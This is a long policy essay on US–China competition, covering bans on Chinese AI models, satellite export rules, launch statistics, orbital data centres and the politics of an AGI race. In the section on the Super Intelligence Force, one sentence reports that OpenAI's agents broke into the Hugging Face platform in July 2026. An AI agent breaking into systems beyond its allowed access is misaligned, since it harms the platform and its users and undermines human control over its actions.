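Kimi K3 revived Washington's interest in restricting Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, describes officials weighing security warnings, limits on government purchases and other regulatory pressure instead of an outright ban. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List in 2025. By mid-October 2026, according to Zhou, the government had not listed the companies accused of distillation.

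The Entity List is a poor tool for banning a company's models, because it does not restrict what others may download from a listed company. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, and Americans can still download its GLM models. A listing can deter cautious business partners, but a ban would need a different law.

Singh reports that a source at a leading Chinese AI company told Nikkei Asia American lawmakers might make it illegal to download and deploy Chinese models. Nvidia has signed open letters against such restrictions. It has a commercial reason, because businesses that run Chinese models still need chips. A ban would also raise costs for the many small and medium-sized American companies that use Chinese models because they are cheap.

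The government could easily enforce a rule about its own purchases by writing it into its contracts. It could also police large cloud providers, which have a lot to lose and offer their models openly. Individuals and small firms would be much harder to stop, because blocking imports of files is no easier than blocking exports. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, because the software and the knowledge behind it spread too easily.

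Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model after an American company has retrained and renamed it. Jin and colleagues sampled American and Chinese models from one public leaderboard and found 189 official releases and 1,792 adapted versions. They also found that researchers at American companies discuss Chinese models in their papers, but the models hardly appear in American patents. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies leave them out of patents for legal and political reasons. If so, some companies might respond to a ban by hiding their use of Chinese models and continuing it.

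### What China keeps from leaving

China has limited exports of some AI technology for years. In August 2020, while Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok's algorithm. Companies in China must also pass a security review before they send some sensitive or large collections of data abroad.

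The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. A government can enforce a travel restriction far more easily than a ban on copying files, because it controls passports and borders. But Chinese developers publish so much of their work that keeping researchers at home protects only what they have not yet published.

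Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could also restrict future models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Foreign users would keep the versions they had already downloaded, but these would fall behind as newer models came out. Beijing would also lose much of the foreign influence it has gained from open release, so it would probably hold back only the most dangerous models.

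## Space: launch, satellites and computing in orbit

The United States tried to keep space technology from China long before it restricted AI chips. In 1999 it put commercial satellites under its arms export rules, and in 2011 it barred NASA from most direct dealings with China. Both policies still apply to China, so there are decades of evidence about their effects.

An even earlier measure backfired. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Caltech rocket scientist accused of being a Communist. He then helped develop China's first ballistic missiles and first satellite. *The History and Future of US–China Competition and Cooperation in Space* (Daniels, 2020) quotes a former navy secretary who called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did."

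### The satellite rules of 1999

From the late 1980s the United States let China launch American satellites. In 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurance brokers wanted an explanation before they would cover more Chinese launches. Loral and another American firm, Hughes, allegedly helped the Chinese launch company find the causes of this failure and an earlier one. Advice that makes a satellite launcher more reliable can also improve a ballistic missile, and neither firm had a licence to give it. The US government fined both heavily. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) describes how Congress then moved commercial satellites to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's strict rules for weapons.

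The rules also applied to foreign satellites with American parts, so a French satellite with a single American component could not fly on a Chinese rocket. The rules had no minimum threshold, whereas even China's rare-earth rule of 2025 had one of 0.1%. European companies responded by advertising "ITAR-free" satellites that supposedly contained no controlled American parts.

American manufacturers lost market share in the years that followed, though estimates of the loss vary widely:

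| Estimate | Before the rules | After | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite Industry Association | 75% | 45% (2000) | – |
| US Air Force and Commerce Department study | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | 69% (2013, added by Hoffner) |
| The Foreign Service Journal | 73% (1995) | 25% (2005) | About 50% |

The trade association's figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000). Hoffner gives good reasons to doubt The Foreign Service Journal's (2025) claim that the rules caused the whole fall to 25%. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order, so some of the early decline came from orders placed before 1999. The dot-com crash also bankrupted several American satellite operators. And the American share had recovered by 2013, when the strict rules still applied. Even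 the best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite turned out to contain controlled American parts that suppliers had shipped without a licence.

In the Air Force and Commerce study, American companies reported that the rules lost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or about 1% of American space revenue. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that treating ordinary communications satellites as weapons did little for national security, because other countries sold similar ones. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's milder rules but kept the ban on sales to China.

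The American rules mainly hurt China's business of launching foreign satellites. The South China Morning Post's *Countdown on hold as US stalls lift-off* describes these launches as grounded for four years. The Chinese government kept ordering rockets for its own satellites, and its space programme grew quickly from about 2000. Daniels attributes this growth to budget increases in the 1990s and thinks the American restrictions are unlikely to seriously hinder the programme. CSET studied the same rules and found that they hindered China's progress but didn't stop it. They worked best while only a few places made the technology, and became less effective as it turned into an ordinary product.

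CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, uses the satellite case as a warning about today's chip controls. The warning is only partly convincing because European companies could already build good satellites in 1999, whereas only ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. By CSET's reasoning, chip controls should therefore delay China for longer, but also weaken as the technology spreads.

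### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf added a clause to the annual spending bill that stops NASA and the White House science office from using federal money to cooperate bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress has renewed it ever since. NASA can still meet Chinese officials at international conferences. It can also work with them directly if it certifies that no sensitive technology will leak, and the FBI now has to agree.

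*Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025) includes opposing views of the law from two specialists. Dan Hart, who has worked at several space companies, says it neither slowed China nor improved human rights there, and that it encouraged China to build a rival space station. He also worries that, although both countries have promised to help astronauts in distress, a Chinese astronaut could not supply an American with oxygen without the right connector and pressure setting. Dean Cheng, an analyst of Chinese security policy, replies that the ban is narrow, that other American agencies still share weather data and collision warnings with China, and that the Chinese military plays a large part in the programme NASA would work with.

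ITIF's *How Innovative Is China's Space Industry?* (2026) goes further than Hart and says that China began developing its Tiangong station in response to the amendment. The dates don't support this, because China adopted a plan for a station in 1992 and launched a small test laboratory in September 2011, only five months after the amendment passed. The amendment may have made Chinese leaders more determined to finish the station, and it removed any chance that they would join the International Space Station instead. Tiangong began operating in 2022.

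### Launches and reusable rockets

The United States launches more rockets than China does, and it has a much larger lead in the mass they carry.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital launches, 2025 | 181 | 92 |
| Orbital launches, January–November 2026 | About 145 | 87 |
| Orbital launches, November 2026 | 12 | 11 |
| Tonnes launched, 2025 | 2,921 | 338 |
| Tonnes launched, part of 2026 | 1,811 | 215 |
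| Satellites launched, part of 2026 | 2,617 | 345 |

The American launch count for 2025 and the first 121 launches of 2026 come from Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, a database kept by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell. The mass and satellite numbers for 2026 are also from Jonathan's Space Pages, and the mass for 2025 is from Aviation Week. China's 2025 total is from Smith (2026), *Despite initial setbacks, Chinese spaceflight expected to see exciting 2026*. ChinaTechNews' *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (2026) counts 70 Chinese commercial launches by the end of September, but this appears to be the national total. *Falcon 9 летает всё реже, но это самая востребованная ракета октября* (2026) and *Россия провела три космических запуска в ноябре, США — 12, Китай — 11* (2026), two monthly tallies from a Russian technology site, complete the 2026 totals.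 They include American launches from New Zealand.

China nearly matched the United States in number of launches in November, partly because SpaceX, the American company that dominates the launch business, is flying its Falcon 9 rocket less often. But the average American launch in 2026 has carried about five times as much mass as the average Chinese one. Mass is a better measure than the number of launches for anyone who wants to put thousands of satellites in orbit.

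Much of the American advantage comes from reusing rockets. The booster, or first stage, is the largest and most expensive part, and most rockets drop it after a few minutes. If it can land and fly again, its cost is spread over many launches:

cost per launch = (cost of the booster ÷ number of flights) + new upper stage + repairs and operations

A booster that costs $40 million (an invented figure) adds $40 million to the cost of a launch if it flies once, but only $2 million per launch if it flies 20 times. Reuse also means a company needs to build far fewer boosters, so it can launch more often. After enough flights, the upper stage becomes the main expense. SpaceX's much larger Starship is meant to save that cost too by reusing the upper stage, which a launch tower caught for the first time in November 2026.

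China recovered its first orbital booster on 10 July 2026. The Long March 10B descended into a frame on a ship, where a grid of tight cables caught it, according to an Ars Technica report reposted by SoylentNews. The booster needs no landing legs, which leaves more of its capacity for cargo. The rocket can lift about 16 tonnes to low orbit, slightly less than a Falcon 9. LandSpace, a private Chinese company, attempted a recovery on 19 August, according to Global Times' *Zhuque-3 Y2 landmark recovery test marks China’s dual-track reusable rocket development* (2026). *Touchdown! Private Chinese rocket aces landing on 2nd-ever flight* confirms that the booster landed.

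SpaceX first landed a booster in 2015, so China is more than ten years behind by that measure. Landing a booster is easier than making it fly again cheaply. SpaceX needed another 15 months to refly one, and the Falcon 9 has since flown more than 700 times. The Long March 10B's state-owned developer planned a reflight by the end of 2026. China will probably close this gap faster than it opened, because its engineers know reuse works and have two successful designs of their own.

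### Starlink and its Chinese rivals

SpaceX uses most of its launches for Starlink, a network of just over 11,000 satellites that provides internet access from low Earth orbit. China is building two similar networks, Guowang and Qianfan, and ITIF puts their combined target at about 28,000 satellites by 2030. Together they must still have less than a tenth as many satellites as Starlink, because China launched 371 satellites of all kinds in 2025 and 345 in the part of 2026 that McDowell had counted.

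China will almost certainly miss its target of launching 28,000 satellites within four years. EveryLaunch's *Every launch this week* (2026) lists a Long March 8A flight in November with nine Guowang satellites. At nine per rocket, 28,000 satellites would take more than 3,000 launches, which would take over 30 years at China's current rate. Reusable rockets and bigger loads would shorten that considerably, but hardly to four years.

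Starting late is a disadvantage because radio frequencies are scarce. Two networks that use the same frequency in the same part of the sky can interfere with each other. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, therefore keeps a register of frequencies, and an operator that files later generally has to avoid interfering with earlier ones. To discourage operators from filing just to reserve frequencies, the rules require them to put their first satellite into use within seven years. They must then launch 10% of the network within two years, half within five and all of it within seven. A country that can launch quickly can therefore keep claims that a slower country would lose.

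Orbits are scarce in a different way. Nobody owns an altitude, but thousands of satellites at one altitude leave less room for others to pass safely. Later operators have to plan around those satellites or choose another altitude. Starlink was the first very large satellite network, so SpaceX could take some of the most convenient orbits.

### How satellites serve military AI

Satellites help armed forces find a target, pass on its position and guide a weapon to it. Suppose an army is looking for a group of ships:

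1. A satellite photographs the sea or scans it with radar, which also works at night and through cloud.
2. An AI model picks out objects that look like ships and compares them with earlier images and intercepted radio signals.
3. A communications satellite relays the likely positions to a headquarters, where officers or software choose what to attack.
4. A missile steers towards the ship with the help of navigation satellites.

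AI helps most with the second step, because satellites collect more images than people can examine. It can also run on the satellite. An image covering 10,000 square kilometres, with pixels half a metre wide, has 40 billion pixels and takes about 60 gigabytes. Sending it down at one gigabit a second would take eight minutes, roughly as long as a low satellite stays in view of a ground station. If a model on board crops out 100 possible ships and the satellite sends only those crops, at one megabyte each, the transmission takes less than a second. The models that do this are small and specialised, so a country doesn't need a frontier language model, let alone AGI, to benefit.

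ITIF judges that China leads the United States in several kinds of Earth observation. Most imaging satellites fly low, where they capture more detail but pass over any one place within minutes. China's Yaogan-41 orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, in step with the Earth's rotation, so it can observe one large region continuously. According to ITIF, Chinese military satellites can track objects as small as a car across the Indo-Pacific. China's BeiDou navigation system has 50 active satellites, compared with 37 for the American GPS.

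The United States is well ahead in satellite communications. A signal takes about 4 milliseconds to travel up to a satellite at 550 kilometres and back down, compared with about 240 for one at 36,000 kilometres. The shorter delay helps with flying drones or coordinating fast attacks. A network of thousands of satellites is also hard to disable, as Ukraine's army has found with Starlink. ChinaTechNews cites defence analysts who expect China's Guowang and Qianfan networks to give the Chinese military secure communications of this kind.

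### Anti-satellite weapons and Golden Dome

China destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile in 2007, and the United States shot down a failed spy satellite in 2008. A missile is a poor weapon against a constellation, because each shot destroys one cheap satellite and leaves debris that endangers the attacker's satellites too. Jamming, which drowns out a satellite's signals, is easier to repeat and deny. An attacker can also feed a satellite false data or blind its camera with a laser.

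China is also practising close approaches between satellites. Smith reports that two experimental Chinese satellites separated in early 2026 after what observers believe was a docking and refuelling test. A satellite that can refuel another could also push it out of position. The US Space Force calls such manoeuvres "dogfighting in space" and, according to ITIF, plans to develop similar technology. Outsiders can't tell from a satellite's movements what its owner intends, so each side has reason to treat the other's repair vehicles as possible weapons.

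Golden Dome, the missile defence system that Trump announced in May 2025, would put American weapons in orbit. It is supposed to include interceptors that hit a missile in its first few minutes of flight, while its engines are burning and it is easy to see. Trump put the cost of the whole system at $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

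The cost depends mainly on the number of interceptors, which is large because a satellite in low orbit can't stay above a launch site. If each interceptor can reach missiles within 1,000 kilometres, it covers about 3.1 million of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. Keeping one within range of any given site would therefore take about 160 interceptors, spread evenly. Stopping ten missiles launched together would take about 1,600, even if none missed. China could overwhelm such a defence by adding missiles at one site, since each would require about 160 more interceptors. Cheap launches lower the system's cost but don't remove this disadvantage.

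### The race to the Moon

Three American astronauts and a Canadian flew around the Moon in April 2026 on NASA's Artemis II mission. Next Wave Wire's *NASA Alters Course in Moon Push* (2026) reports that NASA changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a 2027 test in Earth orbit, where the crew will practise docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. Artemis IV is to land two astronauts near the Moon's south pole in 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) says that, as of October, NASA still planned to land in 2028 and would wait for tests before choosing a lander.

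China aims to land astronauts on the moon by 2030. NDTV's *NASA Artemis-II Success Sharpens Focus On China's 2030 Crewed Landing Goal* describes a plan with two Long March 10 rockets, one carrying the crew and the other the lander. The two craft would meet in lunar orbit, and two astronauts would go down to the surface. China tested the lander's ascent and descent in 2025 and the crew's escape system in February 2026, but it still has to prove that the full rocket works. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thinks it "very plausible" that China will meet its deadline.

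NASA's schedule for landing on the moon is two years ahead of China's, but it depends on landers that the agency's inspector general says have run into technical problems. A two-year delay would make the race close. The winner would gain prestige and perhaps more partners for its lunar base, but who lands first has little to do with either country's AI.

### Why companies want computers in orbit

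Plans for orbital data centres link space and AI more directly. Sunlight is stronger above the atmosphere, and a satellite that follows the line between day and night can stay in the sun almost all the time. In that orbit, a square metre facing the sun receives about 33 kilowatt-hours of light a day, compared with 4 to 6 at a typical site on the ground. This is the basis for the claim that a solar panel can produce up to eight times as much energy in orbit as on the ground.

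Electricity on the ground is too cheap to justify moving computing into orbit. Suppose, as a guess, that a satellite uses 250 kilowatts and weighs five tonnes. Launching it at $1,500 a kilogram, roughly today's lowest price, would cost $7.5 million. The same electricity on the ground would cost about $900,000 over five years at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Google's researchers calculated in 2025 that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram for orbital computing to compete, and they thought this could happen by the mid-2030s. Speed is the stronger attraction, because operators don't have to wait for a grid connection, planning permission or local consent.

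Heat is a harder problem than it sounds, because space has no air or water to carry it away. A data centre there can lose heat only by radiating it, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate:

heat shed per square metre of panel = 2 × ε × σ × T⁴

The 2 is for the panel's two sides. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and T is the temperature in kelvins. A panel with an emissivity of 0.9 at 300 K, or 27 °C, sheds:

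2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 830 watts per square metre

Radiating one megawatt of heat therefore takes about 1,200 square metres of panel, ignoring any sunlight the panel absorbs. That area would cool about 700 H100s, assuming each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, as it does in a data centre on the ground. A cluster of 10,000 would need about 17,000 square metres, or more than two football pitches.

The amount of heat a satellite can shed depends strongly on the temperature of its radiator. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that each satellite would have 110 square metres of two-sided radiator and up to 250 kilowatts of power. That radiator would shed only about 91 kilowatts at 27 °C (300 K) and about 170 at 77 °C (350 K). Shedding all 250 would require about 113 °C, which is hotter than most chips can tolerate. Either the computers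 will use much less than the peak power, or the satellite will need heat pumps, which use power themselves.

Radiation in orbit can also corrupt calculations by flipping bits in memory, and it slowly damages chips. Shielding adds weight, while extra copies and error checks use computing power. A chip that fails in orbit will probably stay broken, whereas a technician on the ground can replace one within hours.

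Large training runs also need very fast links between chips. Starlink satellites use laser links that carry roughly 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second, while the 2022 export rules used 600 gigabytes a second as the threshold for a fast link on a single chip. Google's Suncatcher design would fly satellites a few hundred metres apart so that their lasers could carry much more data. Inference is easier because one satellite can answer a user's question on its own.

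### What is in orbit and what is on paper

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch Starmind, a network of up to a million computing satellites. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* reports that Elon Musk has promised a first launch in late 2027 and many more in 2028, with Nvidia supplying the processors. According to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026), the licence requires only one working satellite by November 2033, then 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040.

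| Project | Known hardware in orbit | Filed or announced |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's Starmind | None | Up to a million satellites |
| Google's Suncatcher | A processor that ran in October 2026 | Clusters of satellites flying close together |
| Starcloud (American start-up) | A satellite with an Nvidia H100, from late 2025 | Much larger orbital data centres |
| Blue Origin's Project Sunrise | None | An application to the FCC |
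| China's Three-Body constellation | 12 satellites, launched in May 2025 | About 2,800 satellites |

Starcloud has shown that a modern AI chip can work in orbit by using an H100 there to run a small language model and train a tiny one. Three-Body, a project of the Chinese company ADA Space and the state-backed Zhejiang Lab, has more satellites, but their computers are weak and meant mainly to process images on board. Its developers claimed that the first 12 satellites can together perform 5,000 trillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, that equals about two and a half H100s, and the finished network, planned to perform a million trillion operations a second, would equal about 500. The finished network could be very useful for military surveillance, but it could not train a frontier model.

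SpaceX's plan is large enough to matter if it works. SpaceX would have to launch about 12,500 satellites a year to reach 100,000 by November 2035, assuming a first launch in late 2027. That is more than three times as many as the United States launched in 2025, its record year. Amazon, which has a rival network, told the FCC that deploying the full million satellites could take centuries. That estimate assumes launch rates that Starship should greatly exceed if it flies routinely.

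The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has linked Starmind to the race for advanced AI. Mathur's *Data centres in space?* quotes him as saying that data centres are "essential to sustaining America’s leadership in SI," short for superintelligence. Orbital data centres will probably not play much of a role in the next few years. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 250-kilowatt satellite could run about 180 H100s. A thousand such satellites would hold about 180,000, or about three days of Nvidia's expected production for 2026. Newer chips do more with the same power, so the satellites' computing capacity might equal a couple of weeks of production. If AGI arrives before the early 2030s, companies will almost certainly have trained it on the ground.

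After that, cheap launches could make computing in orbit a practical alternative for American companies that can't get enough power on Earth. China has less to gain because it has plenty of electricity but too few good chips, and putting chips in orbit doesn't increase their supply.

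## How AGI became a national-security matter in Washington

Washington feared losing an AI race to China before many people there talked about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this fear to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The prospect of AGI heightened this fear because some officials came to believe that a country could recover from falling behind in an ordinary technology but not from losing the race to AGI.

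### The argument, step by step

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, summarizes the reasoning before he questions it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI may arrive soon.
2. AI that can do AI research may then improve itself very quickly.
3. The first country to get there may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
4. That country must therefore not be China.

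The claim about timing needs evidence that AI is approaching human ability across most cognitive work, not just on tests. Much of the evidence consists of forecasts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since shifted to much earlier dates, though experts have no track record of predicting anything like AGI.

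For AI to improve itself quickly, it has to speed up all of AI research, including the experiments, because the slowest part sets the limit:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does it. If AI does 80% of the work 20 times as fast, research as a whole goes about 4.2 times as fast. Research cannot go more than five times as fast while people or scarce chips hold back the other 20%. Those who expect an "intelligence explosion" reply that AI will also take over the remaining work and help design better chips. More than half of the experts in the survey saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

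With a tenfold acceleration, the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average would equal 70 months of ordinary progress, or nearly six years. That assumes China keeps to the ordinary pace for those seven months, which it might not do if, for example, its spies stole the model. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

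*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A government would have to find valuable tasks for it, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if the country that loses the race can still catch up.

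The conclusion about China requires evidence that the Chinese government wants AGI, could build it first, and would use it to dominate others. It also depends on an American AGI staying under American control, which Rendall and colleagues doubt would happen if the United States rushes. The Cairo Review criticizes officials for never specifying the advantages they expected China to gain.

Supporters do not have to prove every step of the argument. If each of the first three steps had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight. Many governments would do a great deal to guard against a one-in-eight chance of permanent domination by a rival. It is harder to judge what they would have to give up for that protection, and whether it would make the danger worse.

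### From AI leadership to AGI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report in 2021, the commission made a case for government action that did not depend on AGI. It warned that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade without such action, and it asked for more research funding, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking machines.

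The officials who wrote the chip controls of October 2022 had considered more extreme possibilities. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, a small group who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did the key work. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked on the commission and had earlier researched threats to human survival at Oxford. In 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, ran a Situation Room exercise on how an AI race with China might unfold. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that the possibilities ranged from trade wars to real wars and perhaps the arrival of AGI. In a speech that September, Sullivan said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, rather than a lead of just a couple of generations.

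After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the idea of a race to AGI spread through Washington, and by 2024 its supporters were making the full case in public. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electricity, and warned that the free world's survival was at stake.

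Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund that invested in chips, energy and data centres, so he stood to gain from the spending he recommended. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) reports that the fund had grown to $45 billion before it collapsed in late July 2026.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that October, and credited the idea to a draft from the research organisation RAND. A group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for supporting democracy, and use their superior armed forces to deter those that refused. The plan depends on the democracies keeping their lead in AI long enough to carry out these steps.

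In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, a reference to the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb. It also recommended giving AI and data centre companies long-term government contracts and top priority in obtaining supplies. This was the fullest official endorsement of a race to AGI, but the commission's recommendations are not binding.

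By 2025, both parties wanted to beat China in AI, whatever they thought of AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Biden's farewell address, in which he said that America, "not China," must lead the world in AI. At a Senate hearing four months later, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of winning against China.

### Keeping chips from China or selling American technology

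If the first country to build AGI wins everything, what matters most is when each country gets there, which depends heavily on compute. The Biden administration tried to slow China down by denying it chips, and the AI Diffusion Rule extended chip controls to the rest of the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that the wish to reach AGI before China was reportedly part of the motive for both policies.

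Several of Trump's advisers rejected the premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, who coordinated AI policy until 2026, said America would win if the world ran on American technology instead of China's. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the aim as exporting the whole "stack," from chips and data storage to models. Success then depends on market share, and a chip sale to a Chinese company can count as a gain because it denies Huawei a customer.

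The AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed this approach. It called for exporting American AI, building data centres faster, removing regulations, and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. The White House still titled it "Winning the Race." *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, points out that such language implies one finish line and one winner, which fits a race to AGI much better than a competition for customers.

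| | Biden administration | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Stop China from reaching AGI first | Have the world use American technology |
| Measure of success | Length of the American lead | Share of the world market |
| Chip sales to China | Help a rival catch up | Can keep Chinese developers dependent |
| Chip sales to friendly countries | Limited by quotas for most countries | Encouraged |

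In practice, the difference was less clear. The Action Plan also called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls, and Trump refused to let Nvidia sell its B30A to China even as he approved the older H200. In November 2026 his administration restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips abroad, much as the Diffusion Rule would have. Sacks also based his argument on how long the American lead was. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts."

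### The Pentagon strategy and the Super Intelligence Force

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy, which holds that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, reports that funding did not follow. It also describes a dispute that began when Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company. The government punished Anthropic even though the company agreed with the security argument and supports strict chip controls against China.

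On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. He also ordered a proposal for a federal definition of the term, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He did not say what the United States had to be first at, and the new vocabulary makes it harder to tell whether the government is aiming for AGI or a general lead in AI.

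The force coordinates the government's work on AI but is not a regulator. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend government action, so its report would be due in early February 2027. It must also review how companies report breaches and other incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and lawmakers of both parties were demanding action, so fear of AI accidents contributed to the force's creation, along with competition from China.

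### How companies used the China argument

The unpublished paper "When the chips are down" (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to get what they wanted from Washington. Lu's summary in Transformer draws on testimony, advertisements, submissions to the government and press reports, and compares them with the policies companies sought and the contracts they won. It also examines the money and careers that connect companies, foundations and officials.

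The researchers find that companies used the argument against regulation as early as 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition could cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million and opposes policies it says would help China gain superiority in AI.

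Companies made the same argument when seeking military contracts. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch."

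OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times. The company cited competition with China in asking for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and freedom to train on copyrighted material. It got the first two, but the plan did not address copyright.

These records are good evidence of what companies argued, but much weaker evidence that their arguments decided policy. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, for example, but his stated objection was that the bill covered the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Lobbying probably contributed to the increase, but the national security commission had recommended a much larger one.

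Hashim and Lu also have ties to the people they describe. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also supports the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. It has funded CSET, RAND and a programme that placed AI fellows in government, all of which Transformer counts among the influences on Biden's policy, and it has close links with Anthropic. Lu discloses the funding, and the article criticises both the foundation's network and its opponents. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies risks from advanced AI, had already argued that the race is largely a fiction, so he was not neutral on the question.

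Other critics focus more on what the companies gain. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the race brings American AI companies government patronage. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* notes that industry makes most AI breakthroughs, unlike in the nuclear arms race. When the government speeds up the AI race, it therefore speeds up the work of private companies, which welcome the help.

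Company lobbying cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the narrative largely to officials and policy commentators who saw AI's military uses as vital to national security. Companies also use the threat from China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants fewer chips sold to China, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world, so they cannot both have invented the threat to get the same policy.

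### The security case without AGI

The United States has reasons to worry about Chinese AI even if AGI is decades away. Williams (2025) expects AI to become an ordinary technology like electricity, but still thinks leadership in AI could upset the balance of power. In March 2026, American intelligence agencies called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and warned that AI had already influenced targeting in recent wars.

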